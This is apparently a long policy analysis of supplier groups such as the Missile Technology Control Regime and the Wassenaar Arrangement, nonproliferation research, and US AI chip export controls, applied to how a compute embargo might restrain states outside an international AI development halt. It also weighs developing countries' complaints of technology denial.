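The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in April 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. It controls rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The founders based the weight on a fairly crude nuclear warhead and the distance on the size of the most compact regions where such a weapon might be used.

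Everything above this line falls into Category I, along with the main parts, such as stages, guidance systems and large engines. The MTCR classifies rockets by what they could do, whatever their owners plan to do with them. Engineers can trade weight for distance, so a rocket that normally carries 300 kilograms much further than 300 kilometres may still count. Civilian space launchers also count because their technology is, in the MTCR's words, "virtually identical" to that of ballistic missiles.

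MTCR members apply a strong presumption of denial to Category I goods, whatever the buyer's purpose. They may make exceptions only rarely, after the buyer's government has given binding assurances and the seller's has taken responsibility for how the goods are used. The guidelines currently allow no exceptions for factories that make Category I goods. Members treat less sensitive goods (Category II) more flexibly. As in the nuclear group, each government decides on its own exports, and the guidelines call this its "sole and sovereign judgement".

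In the same guidelines, members promise not to impede national space programmes "as long as such programs could not contribute" to delivering weapons of mass destruction. But a government that takes the warning about launchers seriously can conclude that almost any space programme could contribute, so the promise gave India little protection.

### The cryogenic engine affair

A cryogenic rocket engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which must be kept below about −253 °C and −183 °C respectively. It gets more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines, which makes it valuable for lifting heavy satellites towards geostationary orbit. A satellite in that orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, circles at the same rate as the Earth turns, so it stays above one spot, as many communications satellites must.

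India's space agency, ISRO, wanted such an engine for the upper stage of a new launcher. In January 1991 it signed a contract worth about 2.35 billion rupees with Glavkosmos, the Soviet agency that sold space technology abroad. ISRO would get finished engines and, more importantly, the technology to make its own. Neither India nor the Soviet Union belonged to the missile group, so neither had agreed to any rule against the sale.

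A 1990 act had already written the group's list into American law and required the president to penalise foreign companies and agencies that traded in Category I goods. In May 1992, less than five months after Russia became an independent state and inherited the contract, the United States sanctioned both ISRO and Glavkosmos, barring them from American government contracts and export licences for two years.

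The engine ISRO had ordered clearly fell within Category I of the list, which includes liquid-fuel engines with a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burning time) of 1.1 million newton-seconds or more. It could produce about 73,500 newtons of thrust for roughly 720 seconds, a total impulse of about 53 million newton-seconds, or nearly fifty times the threshold.

The engine was among the least suitable for a weapon and probably would not have helped anyone build a missile. Nobody has fielded a hydrogen-fuelled ballistic missile, because crews would have to load the freezing propellants shortly before launch and could not keep the missile standing ready. Indian officials added that an American company, General Dynamics, had also competed to sell India an engine. But American officials had some reason to distrust India's space programme as a whole, because the Agni missile, first tested in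 1989, used a motor from a civilian satellite launcher as its first stage.

The act also exempted exports that a government inside the group had lawfully approved. If a French company had sold India the same engine with a licence from Paris, it would not have faced these penalties. Russia faced them because it made the sale while outside the group.

Sanctions did not work immediately. On a visit to Delhi in January 1993, President Yeltsin promised that Russia would honour the contract. The United States then threatened penalties against more Russian companies, but it also offered cooperation in space. In July Russia agreed to withhold the production technology. In September the two governments signed agreements that let Russia sell up to eight commercial satellite launches to geostationary orbit by the end of 2000 and brought it into the planned space station project. The United States promised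 to pay $400 million for joint work. Russia also agreed to follow the missile group's guidelines, and it became a member in 1995.

Nobody bargained with India in the same way. Russia said circumstances beyond its control kept it from fulfilling the original contract, and the two countries agreed on a new one for seven finished stages and no technology. ISRO started its own engine project in 1994. Later that year, police in Kerala arrested the engineer in charge, Nambi Narayanan, on charges of selling rocket secrets. Federal investigators found the case false, and India's Supreme Court ended it in 1998, but the project had lost its leader by then.

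India first flew the new launcher in 2001 with one of the Russian stages. Its first flight with an Indian cryogenic engine failed in April 2010, and the second succeeded in January 2014, almost 23 years after the original contract. India had already tested the Agni-V, a solid-fuel missile with a range of about 5,000 kilometres, in April 2012. Withholding the engine therefore set back the satellite programme without keeping India from long-range missiles. It is hard to determine how much of the delay the sanctions caused, because ISRO also had many engineering problems of its own.

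### Inside the missile group

India joined the missile group in June 2016 as its 35th member. Italy had blocked its application the previous year, reportedly because India was holding two Italian marines accused of killing Indian fishermen. Italy dropped its objection once the quarrel over the marines eased. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that India may have joined partly because membership helps make existing long-range missiles look legitimate.

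India and Russia jointly developed the BrahMos cruise missile with a declared range of 290 kilometres, just below the 300-kilometre threshold of the Missile Technology Control Regime, because Russia, as a member, could not easily help a non-member build a longer-range one. In 2017, within a year of joining the regime, India tested a version that flew about 450 kilometres. A threshold for chips would likewise lead companies to design products just below it, as Nvidia did when it made versions of its AI chips for China that fell just below American export limits.

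Members have also adjusted the rules for themselves. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat large drones flying slower than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II, which freed them from the presumption of denial. Ford (2020), the American official then responsible, presented this in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* as a national approach to applying the group's rule, which he could do because the guidelines leave each decision to the seller. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the change was partly meant to increase sales. A non-member that wants a more lenient reading has no comparable option.

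### From a Cold War committee to Wassenaar

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, a committee through which the United States and its allies had kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc since 1949. Any COCOM member could block another's proposed sale of a listed item. After the Cold War, its 17 members agreed to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) record that members continued to use the old lists while they negotiated a successor, that Russia and four former Soviet allies joined the talks in 1995, and that 33 states approved the new arrangement in July 1996.

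The Wassenaar Arrangement could not keep its predecessor's veto because its members included countries that the earlier controls had targeted. Members agree on two lists, one for arms and one for dual-use goods, and each decides alone whether to license a sale. When a member refuses to sell a listed dual-use item to a non-member, it notifies the others, but they remain free to sell. If one of them approves essentially the same sale of a sensitive item within three years of the refusal, it must report the approval within 60 days. The nuclear group, by contrast, asks its members to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused.

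Wassenaar's dual-use list covers ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so exporting them requires a licence, but the exporting country alone decides whether to grant it. In 2019, after pressure from Washington, the Dutch government did not renew a licence for a Chinese buyer. If it had renewed it, the United States could have objected or used its own controls on American parts, but it could not have outvoted the Dutch. If a halting body relied on a common list without a binding rule against undercutting, one willing member could supply every holdout.

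India joined the dual-use group in December 2017 as its 42nd member. The admission criteria mention adherence to non-proliferation treaties, but members accepted India even though it had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The missile group had already done the same. China belongs to neither group, so it could not block India's entry. It is a member of the nuclear group, and has kept India out of it.

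Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Wassenaar has struggled to change its lists. Russia can veto any addition, and the founding documents contain no procedure for expelling a member. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that Russia's veto blocked several proposed controls during 2025. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members still made minor changes, updating entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes and dropping some on temperature sensors. Wassenaar still had 42 members, including Russia, in August 2026, according to the head of its secretariat (Molnár, *General Debate Statement*, 2026).

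Frustrated members have worked around the veto. Late in 2024, WorldECR (2024) reported talk of a "Wassenaar minus one" that would leave Russia out. In practice, governments have adopted the blocked controls in national law, one by one. Since September 2024, the United States has waived certain licences for countries that adopt equivalent controls, which gives them a reason to copy its list. In September 2026, the European Union added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips to its own list, partly to reflect commitments its members had made within Wassenaar (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). The most important controls on AI chips never went through Wassenaar. The United States imposed them on its own from October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on chipmaking machines the next year.

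### Who gets in, who writes the rules, who is excused

| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Missile Technology Control Regime | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1975 | 1987 | 1996 |
| Members | 48 | 35 | 42 |
| Main restraint on sellers | Safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activity | Presumption of denial above 500 kg and 300 km | Licences for listed goods |
| May a member undercut a refusal? | After consulting, for dual-use goods | After consulting | Yes, with a later report for sensitive goods |
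| India | Waiver since 2008, no seat | Member since 2016 | Member since 2017 |
| China | Member since 2004 | Not a member | Not a member |
| Russia | Founder | Member since 1995 | Founder |
| Pakistan | Not a member | Not a member | Not a member |

Every group admits new members by consensus, so a single member can exclude a state for reasons that have nothing to do with weapons, as Italy did over its marines. Consensus works better in a small, friendly group and becomes harder as the group grows, because each new member gains a veto. The founders of a halt would want Russia, India and the Gulf states to join, and each could then block new rules and new members. Russia's conduct in Wassenaar suggests that at least one of them eventually would. MIRI's later draft avoids this by giving only the United States and China a vote, which makes every other member something of an outsider.

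Non-member states have had no say in rules that affect them. In its own account, the nuclear group accepts that outsiders see its guidelines as requirements made without their participation, but says it has always aimed to prevent proliferation while helping peaceful trade. An outsider may attend briefings and may announce that it will follow the guidelines, but the announcement brings "no rights or privileges". Wassenaar holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries, according to Molnár, but they cannot vote on its lists. The Non-Aligned Movement has long objected to such arrangements.

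The nuclear group is fairer than its critics allow in one respect, because its guidelines also apply to sales between members. Most members import much of their nuclear supply, so they give the same assurances as outsiders and have a reason to keep the conditions light. MIRI's draft restricts ordinary advanced chips only when they go to non-members, so its members would not have that reason.

Powerful states have received most of the exceptions. The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The United States reinterpreted the missile rules when they hampered its drone sales. Russia gained satellite launches and a place in the space station by giving up a contract with India, which lost the technology it had ordered. India got an exception in 2008, but only after it had become a nuclear power and a partner that Washington wanted. One can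 defend that waiver as necessary to keep the group together, since Russia and France were eager to sell to India and might have done so anyway. It still went to a state strong enough to bargain, and Pakistan, with a similar legal position and a worse record, did not get one.

India tested its bombs before it won the waiver, and it had long-range missiles before it entered the missile group. A government deciding whether to join a halt could conclude that it should build as many large clusters as it can and negotiate afterwards. The founders could try to prevent this by giving no credit for chips acquired after a fixed date, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested before 1967. India has long called that date arbitrary because it rewarded states that armed early. A cut-off for chips would most favour the United States and China, which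 already own most of them.

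## Measuring whether denial stops an outsider

Refusing to sell to a country harms it, and the sellers can hardly justify that harm if the refusal prevents nothing. Losing the cryogenic engine delayed India's satellites but did not keep it from getting long-range missiles. But one country's history is a poor guide to what denial would do in others.

Two 2014 studies of many nuclear programmes seem at first to disagree. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, concluded that withholding technology no longer stops a state that wants bomb material. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, concluded that the threat of sanctions has kept many states from trying.

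### Building a centrifuge without help

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235, the form that can fuel a bomb. Thousands of centrifuges working in sequence can produce weapons-grade material. Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state can now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he studied 21 programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest staff and equipment.

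Kemp gave more engineering detail in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). The British and American centrifuge teams that started in 1960 had ordinary metalworking tools and never more than 15 technical staff, yet each had a design fit for mass production in about 15 months. The average program took 25 months, and the slowest, Australia's, took almost six years with at most six people. Kemp calculated that 5,000 basic centrifuges could produce enough uranium for about one bomb a year and might cost less than $10 million in 2012 prices. Export controls cover few of the parts, and most of those have substitutes. For example, British engineers ran their first centrifuges off hi-fi amplifiers.

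He also found that illicit foreign help mattered less than people usually assume. The design A. Q. Khan stole for Pakistan was for an advanced machine, and the drawings lacked key manufacturing details. Kemp thinks the theft probably slowed Pakistan down.

Every country in Kemp's sample had already decided to build centrifuges. Governments that gave up because of the difficulty are missing from it, so 14 successes out of 21 overstates an average country's chances. Many of the programmes began in the 1960s and early 1970s, before the nuclear supplier groups existed, and drew on technical reports the US government had published by 1960. Their success therefore doesn't show that they overcame export controls. Kemp's case against the controls rests on the list of parts, since a state that needs almost nothing from the controlled lists loses little when sellers refuse it.

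Obtaining centrifuges also does not guarantee a weapon. Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counted 17 projects that had a clear order from the top to produce one. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, and they took about 17 years. If technical difficulty decided the outcome, the later projects should have done better, because the technology had become easier to obtain.

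Hymans blames the slowdown on political leaders who overruled their scientists, as in Iraq, which spent about a billion dollars in the 1980s and made almost no enriched uranium. He doesn't credit export controls, because the slowdown was already visible in the 1970s and 1980s, when inspections and export bans were weak. Kemp partly agrees. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states held back by their own institutions, and thinks that denying them technology made those problems worse. Denial seems to work best against governments that run large projects badly. A halting body would find it harder to stop a small, well-run state with good engineers than a larger, more hostile one with a dysfunctional bureaucracy.

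### Deterring a programme before it starts

Sanctions rarely persuade a government to abandon a nuclear weapons programme once it is under way. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argued that this record is misleading because leaders weigh the risk of sanctions before they start. On his account, the states with most to lose never begin, so sanctions are imposed only on those that can bear them.

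A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 20 states would like a bomb and a credible threat of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five go ahead, and sanctions later stop one. Anyone who counted only imposed sanctions would find one success in five, although the policy had stopped 16 of the 20 states.

Miller tested the idea on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and detailed histories of South Korea and Taiwan. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law. He found that from then on, only inward-looking governments with few ties to the United States pursued the bomb. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen states started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards. South Korea and Taiwan had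 already started programmes and both faced dangerous neighbours, but they stopped because they needed American support.

It is hard to be sure that sanctions caused the decline, because states that depend on the United States often have its military protection too and so have less need of a bomb. The political scientists in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, mostly found the case for sanctions in Miller's later book convincing. But Julia Macdonald pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group appeared in the same years, which makes its effect difficult to separate from that of sanctions. Andrew Coe thought Miller had neglected the Soviet Union, which was also restraining its allies.

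Coe's objection is encouraging for a halt led by the United States and China, because a holdout would then have no rival patron to turn to. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects most countries with many advanced chips to depend on trade with the United States, China or both. If that is right, the countries best able to break a halt are also the ones a threat is most likely to deter. The threat would do little to deter a state that had already cut itself off, but such a state would probably own fewer chips.

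An embargo also has to end if the holdout stops training. Miller (2019) urged the US government to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful once a state agrees to a bargain, so that sanctions stay useful. If a holdout expected the embargo to continue regardless, the embargo would give it no reason to stop.

The two studies suggest that a body enforcing a halt should expect more from threatening a state's trade than from denying it any particular machine. Kemp reached a similar view, telling MIT News that governments must address the fears and ambitions that make states want weapons. He would still keep some controls because they slow the spread of better centrifuges.

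### Why chips might be different

AI chips are much harder to make than basic centrifuges, and far fewer firms make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A buyer refused by one centrifuge supplier can try another, which is often impossible with chips.

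Kemp thinks the barrier to centrifuges fell because the technology stood still while countries' industries caught up. The best chips keep improving, so a country that learned to make the chips of 2020 would still be behind. But training depends on the total number of operations, so a developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, with more electricity and time.

### Four years of American chip controls

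The closest thing to a test is the US effort to keep advanced AI chips from China, which began in October 2022. The first rules covered chips that both calculated and exchanged data with one another very quickly. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the H100 but exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek trained the model underlying DeepSeek-R1 on 2,048 H800s in about two months.

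The Commerce Department closed that gap in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. In April 2025 the department also required a licence for the H20, which Epoch AI says gave smugglers a further incentive. The government allowed H20 sales again that summer.

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published a rule that covered the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers:

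- Eighteen close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy without a limit.
- About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, faced a presumption of denial.
- Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and the Gulf states, got a quota of roughly 50,000 H100s each up to the end of 2027, with routes to more for approved companies and for governments that made agreements with Washington.

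The quotas were too large to impose anything like a halt. A country that put 50,000 H100s into one cluster could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's limit, in about 47 days. Buyers could also order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and those did not count towards the quota. The chips from a single order of that size could reach MIRI's limit in two weeks.

Nobody learned whether the tiers would have worked, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It objected to the paperwork and said that putting dozens of countries in a second tier damaged relations with them. A halting body that set quotas by country could expect the same complaint from the same governments.

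The older controls on China stayed in force. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming denial, but it tightened access again that November.

### Smuggling and home-made chips

Smuggling grew as the controls tightened. In 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington guessed that a few hundred controlled chips, or at most a few thousand, would reach China illegally that year. In June 2025, CNAS researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist judged in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smuggling was probably undermining the controls significantly. When CNAS announced the paper, it put the number for 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for stricter controls,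 uses a figure of 140,000, worth $5–7 billion.

The range is wide because smugglers hide what they do. Allen, an analyst who testified to Congress, described smugglers who learned of a coming inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China, and put those numbers on other machines. But even the lowest estimate is enough to worry a body enforcing a halt. Gathered in one place, 10,000 smuggled H100s could reach MIRI's limit in under two and a half days.

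China has also tried to make the chips it can't buy. According to 2025 figures from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Huawei could make only about 200,000 AI chips a year, while Chinese demand was an estimated 1.8 million H20s. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. That would still fall well short of demand, but it would be enough for several very large clusters.

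### What the gap between models can show

Chinese models have nevertheless stayed close to American ones. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The gap is probably wider if unreleased American models are counted.

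A three-month gap is a small result for four years of controls if the aim was to stop China from training capable models. Supporters can answer that the gap might have vanished without the controls, and can cite DeepSeek's chief executive, who has called the shortage of chips his company's main obstacle. Neither side can prove its case from the gap alone, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

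The shortage and the small gap are easier to reconcile if the shortage falls mainly on users other than the leading laboratories. Suppose a country wants 100,000 chips and gets 20,000. If its government gives all 20,000 to its best laboratory, that laboratory can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months, while the country's hospitals, universities and small companies get nothing. An embargo that cuts a country's total supply by 80% may therefore leave its most dangerous project almost untouched. Only a cut deep enough to leave the largest project with too few chips to continue would stop it, and everyone else in the country would lose their chips first.

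The Chinese case is a poor model of a halt in several ways, most of which make restraining an outsider look harder than it would be. The United States designed the controls to keep a lead over a competitor, and for much of the period it let China buy chips just below the limit and rent better ones abroad. China also has the largest chip industry of any likely outsider, and if it joined the halt, no remaining holdout would come close to matching it.

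American laboratories also kept releasing better models, and a follower can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. One US official told Reuters in November 2026 that the US government considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, though people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. During a halt, members would release no stronger models to distill.

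On the other hand, a state that rejected a worldwide halt might want chips more urgently than China does now, because it would have no competitors and could hope to finish first. Smugglers would then charge more, and more people would take the risk.

### How fast the restraint wears off

Even a perfect embargo weakens as algorithms improve. The threefold yearly drop that Scher and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put the improvement at about sixfold a year.

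How long an embargo lasts depends on three quantities. D is the number of operations a dangerous model needs when the halt begins, C is the number the outsider can perform in a year, and r is the factor by which the requirement falls each year. The embargo stops working after t years, where

t = ln(D ÷ C) ÷ ln(r).

Nobody knows D, so the table uses 10^26 FLOP, a reasonable guess at the training compute of a leading model in late 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released that year took less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. As before, the table assumes each H100 runs at half its rated speed, so 1,000 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in a year. The last column assumes that a halt has stopped most research and the requirement falls by a factor of only 1.5 each year (r = 1.5). That rate is illustrative,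 since nobody has measured one.

| Outsider's H100-equivalents | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.5 years | 3.3 years | 15 years |
| 100 | 3.8 years | 2.3 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 1.7 years | 1.0 year | 4.6 years |
| 10,000 | Already too late | Already too late | Already too late |

If D were ten times higher, the embargo would last 2.1 years longer at the threefold rate and 1.3 years longer at the sixfold rate, so a tenfold error in estimating the danger matters less than it might seem.

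Satellites can't be relied on to extend these times. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment large enough to stand out on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container that looks ordinary from outside. At the sixfold rate, a state with 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building could train a model that matches the leading models of late 2026 within about two years of the halt, by waiting one year for better methods and then running the chips for a year.

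The MIRI Technical Governance Team hopes that chip failures will reduce a non-member's computing power, since an embargo would stop it from replacing broken chips. This effect is small compared with the pace of research. If a tenth of the non-member's chips failed each year while the compute needed to train a given model fell to a third, its effective training capacity would still grow 2.7-fold a year.

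Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A state with 1,000 chips falls short of 10^26 FLOP in a year by a factor of only 6.4, so one comparable invention would immediately end the embargo's effect on it.

The last column of the table shows why slowing research does more than extending the embargo by a year. With progress at 1.5-fold a year, the same 1,000 chips would take nearly five years to become dangerous. MIRI's draft tries to slow research by forbidding members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, including in non-member states. That could keep many skilled people away from a holdout, and a state with few chips would also struggle to test new ideas. But the holdout's own researchers would still have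 every method published before the halt.

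## Answering the charge of technology denial

An embargo on chips would leave a non-member's hospitals and universities short long before it stopped the country's best laboratory. Governments that have dealt with supplier groups from the outside call it technology denial when sellers refuse a state goods or know-how that it wants for civilian as well as military use. The Non-Aligned Movement has complained of it at every summit since 1998. Anyone who proposes a compute halt will hear the same complaint, which is partly right.

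### What the weapons treaties promised

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and received promises about civilian technology in return. Article IV, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, refers to the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination, provided they respect the treaty's bans on spreading and acquiring weapons. The parties also agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

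The treaties on biological and chemical weapons contain similar promises. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention uses almost the same words about exchange. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars members from maintaining trade restrictions among themselves that conflict with the convention and would hold back peaceful chemistry.

Governments disagree about which rights Article IV of the NPT gives states. In *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna claimed a right to the full national fuel cycle, including uranium enrichment. The United States has long held that the article gives no state a right to any particular technology. The Non-Aligned Movement's *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2019) called peaceful cooperation one of the treaty's fundamental objectives, and the movement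 has since sided with Iran on the fuel cycle.

Indonesia restated the Non-Aligned Movement's case at the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in New York in May 2026, speaking for the movement's members that belong to the treaty. The movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) complained that "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries persist, partly because of export control groups that exclude those countries. It also described any attack on a peaceful nuclear facility, even one under construction, as a grave violation of international law. A halting body that considered bombing a data centre should expect these governments to condemn the attack.

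The conference ended in deadlock (Alam 2026, *Beyond Deadlock*). The news agency IPS reported that on the last day the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that nuclear-armed states were wrong to assume they could neglect their own promise to disarm while other states kept theirs.

One passage of the Indonesian statement would help a body enforcing a compute halt answer the charge of technology denial. The movement demanded a "total and complete prohibition" on transfers of nuclear technology to states that are outside the treaty and keep their facilities closed to inspectors. It named no states, but the description fits India, Pakistan and Israel. India and Pakistan belong to the movement but not to the treaty, so Indonesia was not speaking for them. The movement's treaty members evidently accept that suppliers in the treaty may refuse a state that stays outside it. They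 object when suppliers refuse states that have accepted the treaty's duties or make exceptions for states that have not.

The Chemical Weapons Convention already restricts trade with non-members. Since 2000, its members have been barred from trading certain chemicals with them, including thiodiglycol, which is used to make both mustard gas and ink. Nearly every state has joined the convention, and the ban has not stopped developing countries from supporting it.

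The analogy holds only for a halt that any state may join. A government that stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention chose to lose the trade. If a halt's members never invited a small state, or refused to admit it, they could not say it had made the same choice.

### Pakistan's complaint

The United Nations' *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2022) collects the views of 32 governments and the European Union on peaceful uses of technology. Pakistan gave the fullest version of the complaint about technology denial.

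The charge of technology denial starts from a gap in the treaties. Except for the Chemical Weapons Convention, they do not list the goods that sellers must control, so governments and supplier groups wrote the lists. A few sellers, meeting outside a treaty, may therefore decide what a buyer can have even if the buyer has accepted every duty in that treaty. Pakistan called the supplier groups "cartels".

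Pakistan also charged that sellers do not judge each order on its merits. Some keep lists, not all of them public, of countries that face a presumption of denial. According to Pakistan, a buyer on such a list gains nothing by promising peaceful use or offering inspections after delivery. Officials also use "catch-all" rules to stop goods that are on no control list, including basic items for health and education. Yet the same suppliers granted India its nuclear waiver. Pakistan wanted all treaty members to negotiate the control lists, and a UN body to review refusals that deprive a country of technology it needs for development.

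Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it has no rights under Article IV, which apply only to parties. Its complaint also omits A. Q. Khan's sales of centrifuge technology, the reason many suppliers distrust it. But neither weakness undermines its objection to the procedure, since a state with a perfect record would have no more say over the lists.

Egypt similarly objected in the same report that governments had developed the groups outside the UN's negotiating bodies. China wanted exporters, importers and users to settle the rules together.

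Cuba supplied the most detailed evidence of harm. It reported that several regular suppliers, including the German firms Sartorius and Merck, stopped shipping in 2020, and that it could not get 32 items for making and testing its COVID-19 vaccines. Cuba blamed the American embargo, which also covers foreign medical equipment with more than 10% American content. Because the United States runs the embargo alone, Cuba's account is weak evidence against the supplier groups, but it is better evidence of what happens when a state applies its export rules to goods made abroad, as the members of a halt might do with chips.

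### Resolution 76/234 and its successors

China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly in 2021. The Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), usually known as Resolution 76/234, declares that undue restrictions on exports to developing countries persist, and that control arrangements should be transparent and open to all states. Its main demand is milder, that states should take concrete steps to promote peaceful cooperation and keep no restrictions that conflict with their existing obligations.

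China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) lists 27 sponsors, 13 of them African. They include Pakistan, Cuba and Ethiopia, as well as four members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group: China, Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. A government can evidently value one supplier group while resenting others.

On 24 December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Australia voted against it and later said its premise was false because supplier groups do not obstruct peaceful trade. The United States thought the resolution would start a process to solve a problem that did not exist. Canada saw it as an attempt to undermine the groups, and Germany feared that it would weaken the treaties against weapons of mass destruction.

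China won only limited support in the vote. Even if every vote in favour had come from the Non-Aligned Movement, more than 40 of its roughly 120 members would have withheld their support. Some may have disliked the sponsor or the timing, and others may be content with the existing rules, under which they buy or sell controlled goods.

The General Assembly passed a successor, Resolution 77/96, in December 2022, another in 2024 and a fourth in December 2026. In *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency, 万 and 曹 (2026) quoted the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun on the latest vote. He linked the resolution to AI, saying it was advancing quickly while the technology gap between rich and poor countries widened, and he condemned the abuse of export controls. He said the resolution had again passed by a large margin but gave no figures.

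Four non-binding resolutions have not created a legal right to technology, and the main suppliers' opposition to the first makes it hard for such a right to form by custom. An embargo on chips would not necessarily conflict with the resolution's text either, if the members had first cleared it under their trade treaties. The resolution is mainly useful to a halting body as a rough count of the governments that would be suspicious of it.

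### Testing the suppliers' replies

Suppliers usually reply that they refuse very little. In the 2022 report, the United States estimated that export controls apply to 1% or less of world trade and that it refuses a single-digit percentage of licence applications. The European Union reported 603 refusals in 2019, worth 0.02% of its exports to the rest of the world. Controlled goods made up 2.2% of those exports, so the refusals, worth roughly €450 million, came to about 1% of controlled trade.

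These figures show that the controls hardly affect trade as a whole, but not what any one country lost, because most of the 603 refusals could have fallen on a few buyers. They also leave out sales that nobody applied for. Suppose a country's companies want 100 controlled machines but apply for only 40 because they expect the other 60 to be refused. If officials refuse two of the 40, the official refusal rate is 5%, although the country has gone without 62 of the 100 machines. Miller found the same kind of distortion in counts of sanctions.

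Australia went further and said there was no evidence that cooperation among suppliers had ever blocked an export for peaceful purposes. This is hard to believe, because the United States used the missile group's list to punish the sale of a cryogenic engine for a satellite launcher.

A halting body could not answer the charge of technology denial by citing low refusal rates, because under the presumption of denial in MIRI's draft, non-members would face a refusal rate close to 100% for AI chips.

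The suppliers' better argument is that controls make trade possible. An exporter will sell a machine more readily if it trusts the buyer not to divert it. The history of the Australia Group, the supplier group for chemical and biological goods, supports this. In 1984 Australia and other countries began controlling ingredients that Iraq wanted for chemical weapons, but their lists differed, so Iraq could look for a country that didn't control what it needed. Fifteen governments met in 1985 to align the lists. Australia warned the UN that if such groups stopped sharing information, nervous officials would refuse more sales, including harmless ones.

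That argument depends on buyers being able to get the goods by accepting controls. A country that accepts inspections and then receives a reactor has gained from the controls, but Pakistan says it has offered inspections and still faces a presumption of denial. Unless a non-member could buy chips after opening all its clusters to inspectors, members of a halt could not fairly claim that their controls made trade safe.

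The suppliers also say that each state may choose its customers. Under the Nicaragua judgment, that is true unless a state has promised to trade, and parties to the weapons treaties have made a loose promise to do so. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, would mean little if sellers could refuse all peaceful sales to fellow parties without a reason.

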